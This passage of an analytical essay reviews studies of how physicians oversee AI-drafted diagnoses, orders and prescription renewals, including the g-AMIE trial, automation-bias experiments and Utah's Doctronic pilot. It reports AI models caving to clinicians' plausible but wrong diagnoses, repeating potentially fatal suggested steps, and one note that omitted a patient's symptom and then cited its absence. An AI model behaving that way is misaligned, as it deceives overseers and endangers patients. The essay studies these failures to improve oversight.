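Biro and colleagues mainly measured whether physicians removed the errors, not whether they damaged any of the 14 sound drafts. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on both in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They tested g-AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.0 Flash that interviews patients by text chat and then drafts a diagnosis and plan for a physician to review.

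During the interview, g-AMIE must not tell the patient possible diagnoses or what to do about them. A second AI agent screens every reply for such advice and can rewrite the reply up to three times. Independent raters judged that g-AMIE followed this rule in 90% of the interviews, and they found no reply that definitely broke it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a four-part note (the patient's account, the measurements and findings, the assessment and the plan) and a draft message to the patient.

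The physician reviews all this later in a "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The screen shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the message but not the transcript. She then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The study used 60 invented cases, which actors played in text chats. Each case went to g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, none of whom were allowed to give advice. The 20 overseers were more experienced physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice. They did not know whether an AI or a person had written each draft, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

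The overseers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3%). Independent physicians who evaluated the overseers' decisions considered only half of them appropriate. They thought the overseer had not edited the message properly in 26 cases (43.3%) and that there was too little information in another four.

### When the edits made the diagnosis worse

The evaluators also rated the diagnoses before and after editing. The overseers' edits raised the rating in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases, lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. Edits raised the rating in 12 cases when an early-career physician wrote the draft and in 10 when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant did.

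One reason may be that g-AMIE's drafts needed less correction. According to an automated rater, its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians, and the right diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 91.7%. Under the formula that weighs catches against harmful edits, review is most likely to do net harm when few drafts are wrong. This study measured both catches and harmful edits, and harmful edits to the diagnosis outnumbered useful ones by about three to one.

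Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for the list of diagnoses, and evaluators may have marked the shorter versions down, so the 13 lower ratings don't mean that editing would have harmed 13 patients. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression toward the mean. A draft rated near the top of the scale has little room to improve, so even random disagreement between raters will tend to lower its rating.

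The edits also had benefits that the diagnosis ratings don't measure. They tended to improve follow-up plans, although they generally made the choice of tests worse. The overseers often added urgent steps that the draft lacked, and the researchers concluded from reading the notes that the overseers consistently corrected invented details. One such change that sent a patient with a dangerous condition to hospital could outweigh several deleted explanations.

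One of g-AMIE's errors shows why the overseer needs the transcript. A patient mentioned pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical sign of an inflamed gallbladder. The AI left the pain out of the note, then cited its absence as a reason to consider that diagnosis less likely. The note is internally consistent, so a physician who read only the note would find nothing wrong.

Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, has argued for gradually loosening case-by-case control. The results give his argument some support, but the ratings don't weight errors by how much harm they would do.

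Vedadi and colleagues themselves give several reasons for caution:

- The workflow was new to everyone, and the overseers had no specific training in it.
- Overseers could not contact the patient directly to settle a doubt, and some said in interviews that they had wanted to.
- Some overseers edited with billing or later colleagues in mind, and the evaluators may not have had the same purposes in mind when they judged the edits.
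- Actors and text chats leave out much of a real consultation.

The researchers expect people who are used to the system to do better, and call their results a lower bound. Experience would plausibly help clinicians operate the cockpit, but it is less certain to improve their judgment, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

The study also found that overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier Google study, so this was not a direct comparison. The saving would also have been smaller if the overseers had taken the time to fix the 26 messages that evaluators thought they had edited badly.

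### When the physician sends a correction back to the AI

In the cockpit, the physician edits the text herself. Other systems let her reject a draft or explain what is wrong, and the AI then writes a new one. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested what happens after such feedback. They gave AI systems the evidence from each patient's case in stages, as clinicians would have received it, and stopped at the system's first serious error. In some runs they only told the system to reconsider, and in others they stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.

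Physicians rated 150 of these errors. The full correction resolved 73.6% of them, compared with 24.8% for a bare rejection. But 30.2% of the corrected plans had a new, potentially unsafe element within the next two stages, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. The researchers supplied the corrections, so the study does not measure whether a clinician would have noticed the original errors. The results suggest that a physician who catches an error and has the AI fix it should read the new plan as carefully as the old one, which may be hard if she thinks she has just fixed the problem.

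The systems ranged from GPT-5.6 Sol to much smaller open models, so the best current systems may do better than the pooled figures. Chen and colleagues also examined the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis in a set of cardiology cases from a Chinese hospital. In 55.2% of those runs, the system had made at least one decision along the way that could have caused moderate or severe harm, most often by leaving out something urgent or settling on an answer too early. A physician who reads the diagnosis, agrees with it and signs the orders would miss these errors.

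### How much reviewers catch in plans that people wrote

Physicians also miss errors in each other's work. Many radiation oncology departments hold weekly "chart rounds", at which doctors review their colleagues' treatment plans. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) report that researchers secretly added 20 plans with simulated errors to these meetings. The doctors detected 55% of the clinically significant problematic plans.

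That average may be too high for doctors who do not expect a test. *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020), an editorial about the study, reports a detection rate of 33% in the first five weeks and 73% in the last four. More of the senior doctors learned about the experiment as it went on. With 20 plans, these rates correspond to about 3 of 9 and 8 of 11, so chance could explain part of the difference. Still, the early rate is about the same as the catch rate for AI-drafted messages.

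Fatigue and haste probably mattered too. The doctors spent about 75 seconds on each plan, and they caught 75% of the planted errors in the first half hour of the meeting but 25% in the last. The choice of cases may also have lowered the overall rate. The researchers put most of the errors into palliative cases, to avoid treating a patient with a wrong plan by accident, and Chera and colleagues point out that doctors may think such cases need less scrutiny.

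Chera and colleagues also argue that reviewers are less willing to recommend changes late in the process, when a change means redoing work in a hurry. An AI draft is easier to change than a finished radiation plan, but it too reaches the reviewer with all the choices already made.

These results don't show whether people review AI drafts better or worse than human ones. The chart rounds involved different errors and specialists, and a group instead of one reader. The g-AMIE study comes closer to a fair comparison because its overseers reviewed human and AI drafts of the same cases without knowing which was which. But this blinding also removed any effect of knowing that a machine wrote the draft.

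### Errors that are easy to see

Radiotherapy departments used software to draft treatment plans before language models became common, and researchers planted errors in those drafts too. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (2022), physicists reviewed automatically generated plans. Without the checklist, only 25% of the physicists noticed that the overall dose was too high or too low. Reviewers were much better at spotting a wrong reference point or a wrong isocenter (the point where the beams converge) because the plan report displayed both clearly.

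More of the physicists missed the wrong dose, although it sounds like the more alarming mistake. Reviewers may not notice an ordinary-looking number unless they have another number to compare it with.

Reviewers can also notice an error and still approve it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a small 2023 study, five radiation therapists checked scans before software used them for planning. Four dealt correctly with every planted hazard. The fifth named all the errors aloud and understood the risk, but was distracted and approved every scan. In a later step, none of the physicists reviewing the outlines of organs and tumours noticed that some of the scan's slices were missing.

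Review can work very well when errors are visible. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors often produce a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader can spot them without knowing the patient. The same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find because nothing on the page is wrong.

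### A diagnostic assistant that suggests answers during the visit

Physicians may do better if they think about the patient before they see a finished answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and updates a list of possible diagnoses while the physician is still asking questions. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients in April and May 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

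The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

In the consultations without assistance, the assistant still ran but was hidden from the physician. The researchers could therefore see how often physicians reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis on their own, which the trial in Pakistan could not show. The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion. The bottom row is based on the assumption that the suggestion was right whenever the researchers did not class it as wrong.

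| Assistant's suggestion | Hidden from the physician | Shown to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) |

Seeing the assistant's suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and about 18 when it was right. On these figures, physicians moved toward the assistant by about the same amount in both cases, and it helped overall because it was right more often than wrong. However, the increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and after adjustment the plausible range ran from a drop of 3 points to a rise of 37, so the study suggests overreliance but doesn't establish it.

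In 40.4% of these consultations, physicians who never saw the AI's suggestion still made the same mistake as the AI, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. This is the positive covariance that Strigini and colleagues described for mammography. It matters just as much for checking drafts, because even a reviewer who ignored the AI and worked out her own answer would agree with such errors and miss them.

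The benefit also seemed to depend on how hard the case was. Accuracy with the assistant was 44 points higher in the most difficult quarter of cases but about 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this as exploratory. They classified cases by how well the unassisted physicians had done on them, so some cases counted as easy or hard only because those physicians were lucky or unlucky, which exaggerates both the gain and the drop. If some of the drop on easy cases is real, it would matter for drafted orders, most of which concern routine problems.

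### Intensive care physicians who chose a dose first

The highest catch rate in these simulations comes from an experiment posted as a preprint in 2023. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians examined mannequin patients with sepsis in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. For each of six patients, the physician wrote down a dose of fluid and of vasopressor before seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe by choosing extreme doses.

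The researchers then asked each physician whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior or second opinion. When an actor playing the bedside nurse tried to change the physicians' minds, 36 of 38 kept to their decision, but two junior physicians gave in and accepted an unsafe dose.

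The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement, since their own doses for the same patient varied widely, and replacing one reasonable dose with another does no harm. But in daily use, if 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 8 of them along with about 287 safe ones. A hospital would probably abandon the tool, or its staff would learn to reject fewer recommendations and would then stop less than 83% of the unsafe ones.

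Eye-tracking glasses showed that the physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, so something about the dose caught their attention. They did not look more at the explanation on the screen, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong. Noticing the dose seems to have been enough to catch extreme doses, but it would not catch a plan that looks normal and is wrong only because of a fact in the chart, such as a five-month-old creatinine result.

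Errors were easier to catch in this experiment than in an inbox of drafts. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doses were extreme, and the researchers had told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. The physicians had also just chosen a dose themselves, so an extreme recommendation clearly differed from their own. A physician who opens a finished draft has no dose of her own to compare it with unless the system asks her for one. No group saw the AI's recommendation first, so the experiment can't show how much choosing a dose beforehand helped.

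## Trials of ways to make review catch more

Researchers have randomly assigned clinicians to different ways of reviewing AI advice to see which catch more errors. They have tested warnings about doubtful advice, changing who gives an opinion first, and written explanations. Hospitals could also have a second AI read the clinician's plan, but researchers have so far tested this mainly in simulations.

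### Warnings about doubtful advice

The Lahore group whose planted errors had misled AI-trained physicians has since tested a remedy, described in a preprint posted in June, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on medical benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation.

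The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points. The abstract gives only a combined figure for sound and flawed recommendations. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three flawed recommendations would be about 15 points. The gain could have been larger if some physicians distrusted good advice and scored lower on those cases.

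The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The score is also a limited measure of orders. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, a physician could earn 18 points for the best diagnosis but at most one for each correct next step.

According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three is rating its own model's advice.

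A green light on a wrong answer should be rare, since a single model with 98% confidence is enough to turn it orange. But when all three models are confidently wrong, the physician sees a green light, which signals that she can safely relax. The researchers planned to keep a standard safety warning on the screen even then. The registration lists a comparison between colours as a secondary aim. The abstract contains no results by colour and no information on whether green ever appeared beside a flawed recommendation.

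How much this matters depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 wrong plans and would catch a third of them, or about 7, without the light. With the light, she catches 60% of those marked red or orange but only 10% of those marked green. If 2 of the 20 are green, she catches 11. If 10 are green, she catches 7, about as many as without the light. If 15 are green, she catches 4 or 5, fewer than without it.

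The trial probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital, where GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes. In the trial, it rated errors that the researchers had written.

A specific warning seems more promising than a request to think about trust. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a step meant to calibrate physicians' trust in an AI's list of diagnoses did not improve their accuracy. The step included no material or warning to help them recognise that they were trusting the AI too much, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

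### Who should give an opinion first

In the winter of 2024–25, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, and discuss it with the AI before submitting a final answer.

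The physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% before they had any AI help. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a medical order, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

That seems to count against having physicians commit first. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% on its own, so most of the advice physicians saw was good. The trial therefore mainly shows which order helps physicians use good advice, and provides little evidence about which order helps them reject bad advice.

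Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion with physicians who saw the suggestion first. They showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions each, with AI suggestions that were wrong in about one case in five. Some physicians gave a diagnosis alone and then another with the AI's help. Others gave their first diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion, then reconsidered with it hidden. When the AI was wrong, the physicians who had seen its suggestion first did worse. Both groups made two decisions about each photograph, so extra thinking time can't easily explain the difference.

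*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, also reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when the AI's suggestion came first and a language model explained it.

The two studies agree better than they first appear to. An early suggestion can raise accuracy when it is right and lower it when it is wrong. Let *a* be the number of points gained by showing right advice first, and *b* the number lost by showing wrong advice first. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, showing the AI first gives better average accuracy when:

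**e < a ÷ (a + b)**

With invented values of 4 points for *a* and 20 for *b*, the limit is about 17%. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time is well below that, so physicians who saw its answer first would be more accurate on average, but they would catch fewer of its mistakes. A hospital that wants a diagnostic aid might accept that, but one that relies on the physician's signature to stop dangerous orders has more reason to worry about the 5%, particularly if those errors are severe.

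### Explanations that help or mislead

A draft order could come with reasons, so that the physician can check them for flaws. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers, mistakes included, in one of three formats.

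| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| A list of five, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

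Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise wrong answers. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did resist wrong answers better than those who saw the list, but only about as well as those who saw just a diagnosis, so the table gives little evidence that the reasoning itself exposed errors. GPT-4 was also right on one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points separating radiologists who saw the reasoning from those who saw only a diagnosis.

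The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, making a physician less likely to think of a sixth. An order screen that offered our patient's physician three antibiotics, all of which interact with warfarin, might have the same effect.

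Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Primary care physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues apparently did best with the prediction alone. DHInsights reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a language model's explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did make the physicians' confidence better match whether they were right.

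Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice with an explanation misled members of the public but not these physicians. This is only limited reassurance, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Accuracy could fall further among physicians who would usually have chosen the right drug.

AI explanations seem riskiest for beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive different kinds of AI explanation or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students who read misleading explanations were not reliably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so asking them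 how sure they were would not have identified the cases that needed a second look. Inexperienced doctors write many of the orders in a teaching hospital, and results from senior specialists may not apply to them.

Explanations can also fail to offset the effect of biased AI advice on clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with systematically biased AI predictions and to 63.9% when those predictions came with explanations. The 2.2-point difference was not significant.

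An explanation's content may matter more than its presence. The date of the creatinine result used to set a dose gives the physician something to check, unlike a phrase such as "safe first-line treatment". Software would have to take such facts directly from the record, because a language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### A second AI that reads the physician's plan

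When the physician goes first, her answers may influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently. But in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen her answers, compared with 3% when it went first.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this in simulations with 61 difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 configurations in all, and ran each case 20 times. The models first worked from the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's diagnoses, the clinician's proposed next steps and an instruction to do their own analysis.

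When the models were given an expert's notes, they listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain came from copying, since the notes contained the answer. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis and proposed plausible but harmful steps, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often than they had without notes. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

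The models also repeated some of the harmful steps. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Newer models have since replaced both, and a hospital would need to test its own model.

When the reviewing model reads the physician's reasoning, its miss rate in the earlier formula rises on exactly the plans the physician got wrong. Suppose a model would catch 60% of those plans working alone but only 30% after reading the reasoning. A hospital that had tested the model only on its own would expect it to miss 8 of 20 wrong plans, but it would miss 14.

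Discussing a case with the AI may not show whether the diagnosis is correct. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians argued with the models about the diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but when it was wrong, it accepted the correct one in only 26–28% of cases.

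Adding a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning largely restored the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost to misleading notes, and it kept the benefit of expert notes. This prompt and two similar ones also sharply reduced how consistently the models repeated steps with mild or moderate potential for harm. The prompts were less dependable for potentially fatal steps, of which GPT-5 repeated 40.7% without any such prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

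It would be more direct to keep the physician's plan hidden from the second model. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's independent view first when a model tends to conform. The physician could still commit to her own judgment before seeing that view, as long as the software did not pass her answer to the model. Ordinary code could then list the differences between the two. For a drafted order, the second model would have to work without seeing the draft or the physician's edits.

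### What the remedies cost

Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not follow the procedure in every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding those six widened the gap to 92 seconds, which would add about an hour and a half to a physician's day over 60 drafts. Routine refills would take less time than these diagnostic cases, but a physician who writes her own order before opening the draft has already done most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

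It might be enough to ask the physician for one decision, such as the choice of antibiotic, and only for high-risk orders. The physician would then have less to compare with the draft, and the comparison would not reveal a missing blood test unless the question was about monitoring.

Explanations give physicians more to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis. Over 60 drafts, the extra text would come to about 7,500 words, or half an hour to read in full. Many physicians would skim it, and even an unread explanation can make a draft look more thoroughly considered.

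Traffic lights take almost no time to read, but they can become another source of ignored alerts. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of sound ones. In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, 94% of red lights are correct, but in a clinic where 1% are wrong, only 14% are. Physicians in a trial therefore have much better reason to heed a red light. Because green requires full confidence from all three models, orange might also appear on so many drafts that it is no longer informative.

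Every remedy can also reduce the benefit of good advice. This may explain why the physicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues did worse on diagnosis and next steps. Lopez and colleagues measured a similar loss when they kept only the recommendations a model made in more than half of its 20 runs. The filter cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps experts had proposed. Omissions are the most common kind of severe error in AI plans, and a filter that deletes useful tests could add to them. The filter also requires 20 runs for every case.

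These trials used written cases or medical images and required participants to write their own answers. None tested a remedy on physicians signing real orders. Clinics in Kenya have used an AI to check clinicians' decisions during real visits, but there the clinician makes the plan and the AI comments on it. It is still unknown whether a warning, a prior commitment or an explanation would make a busy physician change a dangerous AI-drafted order that she would otherwise have signed.

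## What deployed systems show, and what agreement rates leave out

Since the start of 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has drafted prescription renewals for patients in Utah, and a physician must approve each one before it reaches a pharmacy. Utah officials waived the legal requirements that would have prevented this, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

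A patient proves her identity and chooses the drug to renew, and the AI asks about side effects and changes in her health. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the software then verifies her prescription history through Surescripts, the national prescription network. It also uses a commercial database to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid the drug. If any of these checks finds a possible problem, a physician takes over.

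The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the state's plan to loosen this oversight in three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, the AI issues the prescription and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, with the company checking 10% of cases. If the state means that clinicians will review every renewal in phase two, they would review ten times as many as in the company's version. The pilot was still in phase one in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

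### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May. The AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. In the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all cases, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. For 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows:

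| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

The physicians therefore found the AI too cautious somewhat more often than too bold. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

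When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it. At least one of the two approved 97% of the proposed renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare. Because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, this step could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of the proposed renewals.

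The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible way to judge whether the AI behaves like another clinician, but it does not show whether the clinicians are right.

### The same agreement rate from good and bad review

An agreement rate rises both when the AI makes fewer mistakes and when reviewers stop checking, so Utah's 91% agreement rate is compatible with very different catch rates. Each row in this table describes a hypothetical clinic where physicians review 1,000 proposed renewals and approve 910.

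| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones stopped | Sound ones questioned | Catch rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 72 | 90% | 2 |
| Accurate AI, careless reviewers | 20 | 2 | 88 | 10% | 18 |
| Inaccurate AI, mediocre reviewers | 150 | 50 | 40 | 33% | 100 |

Telling these clinics apart would require finding out which of the 910 approved renewals were wrong. The Utah figures give more detail about the other 90 because those are the ones a second physician examined. The last clinic is probably far worse than anything in Utah, since the pilot is limited to drugs that patients already take, but the agreement rate alone can't rule out a clinic like that.

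Agreement is also a risky target for improving the software. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations physicians found overcautious. If the AI proposed renewal in all 87 of those cases and the physicians approved, overall agreement would rise from about 85% to about 93%. Patients would get their medicines sooner, but the reviewers would not have caught any more errors. If a few of the 87 patients did need a blood test, the tuned system would be less safe despite its higher agreement rate. Utah's AI office seems aware of this, since it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it.

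Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Utah physicians disagreed with the AI much more often, although they were making a different kind of decision.

### What 250 reviewed renewals can rule out

Early accounts of the pilot described a fixed threshold for reducing oversight. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI could handle that class alone. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarises a legal analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that also describes 250 reviewed renewals followed by no human oversight of individual decisions.

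Suppose reviewers find no serious error in those 250. If a share *e* of all renewals contain a serious error and reviewers notice every one, the chance of finding none among *n* renewals is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1.2%, so an AI that makes a serious error in one renewal in 84 could still have a perfect record. To lower the bound to 0.1%, physicians would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding an error.

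The 1.2% bound also holds only if reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share *r*, the bound rises to roughly 1.2% ÷ *r*. Physicians caught about one third of the erroneous drafts in the simulated inbox, and at that rate the bound would be about 3.6%.

Pooling a whole drug class can also hide a problem with one drug. If a drug accounts for a tenth of the renewals in its class, reviewers will see it only about 25 times before the AI takes over. The upper bound for that drug is 11%, even if reviewers catch every error.

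At the Utah rate, physicians would question about 22 of 250 proposals, and someone would have to decide which were unsafe. Doctronic has rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk. The worst were "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. These ratings would leave out any dangerous renewal that a physician approved, because they cover only disagreements.

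Utah has approved other pilots with similar thresholds. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines, must have a physician involved in the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne in October. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. The AI issues prescriptions for the next 400 patients by itself, with weekly review afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

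A monthly sample of 10% would probably miss scattered errors. Suppose the AI writes ten wrong prescriptions in a month, and the physician notices a third of the wrong ones she reads. She has about a 29% chance of finding even one. She would be more likely to notice a mistake that the AI repeats in hundreds of prescriptions. This may be acceptable for Nolla, because its pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

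### What the reviewing physicians could not see

The Utah physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Much of that information comes from the patient's answers and pharmacy records of filled prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such records may leave out, including recent laboratory values, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and some drug reactions. A hospital may have stopped a drug last month while the old prescription still looks active. If the patient doesn't mention this, the AI and the physician will probably agree to renew the drug.

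The pilot reduces the danger by excluding short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so our 74-year-old could not use it for her antibiotic, and presumably not for warfarin. But its list of eligible drugs included apixaban and rivaroxaban, newer blood thinners that can also cause serious bleeding. The office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill of these drugs, and that the company have current laboratory values on file. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list.

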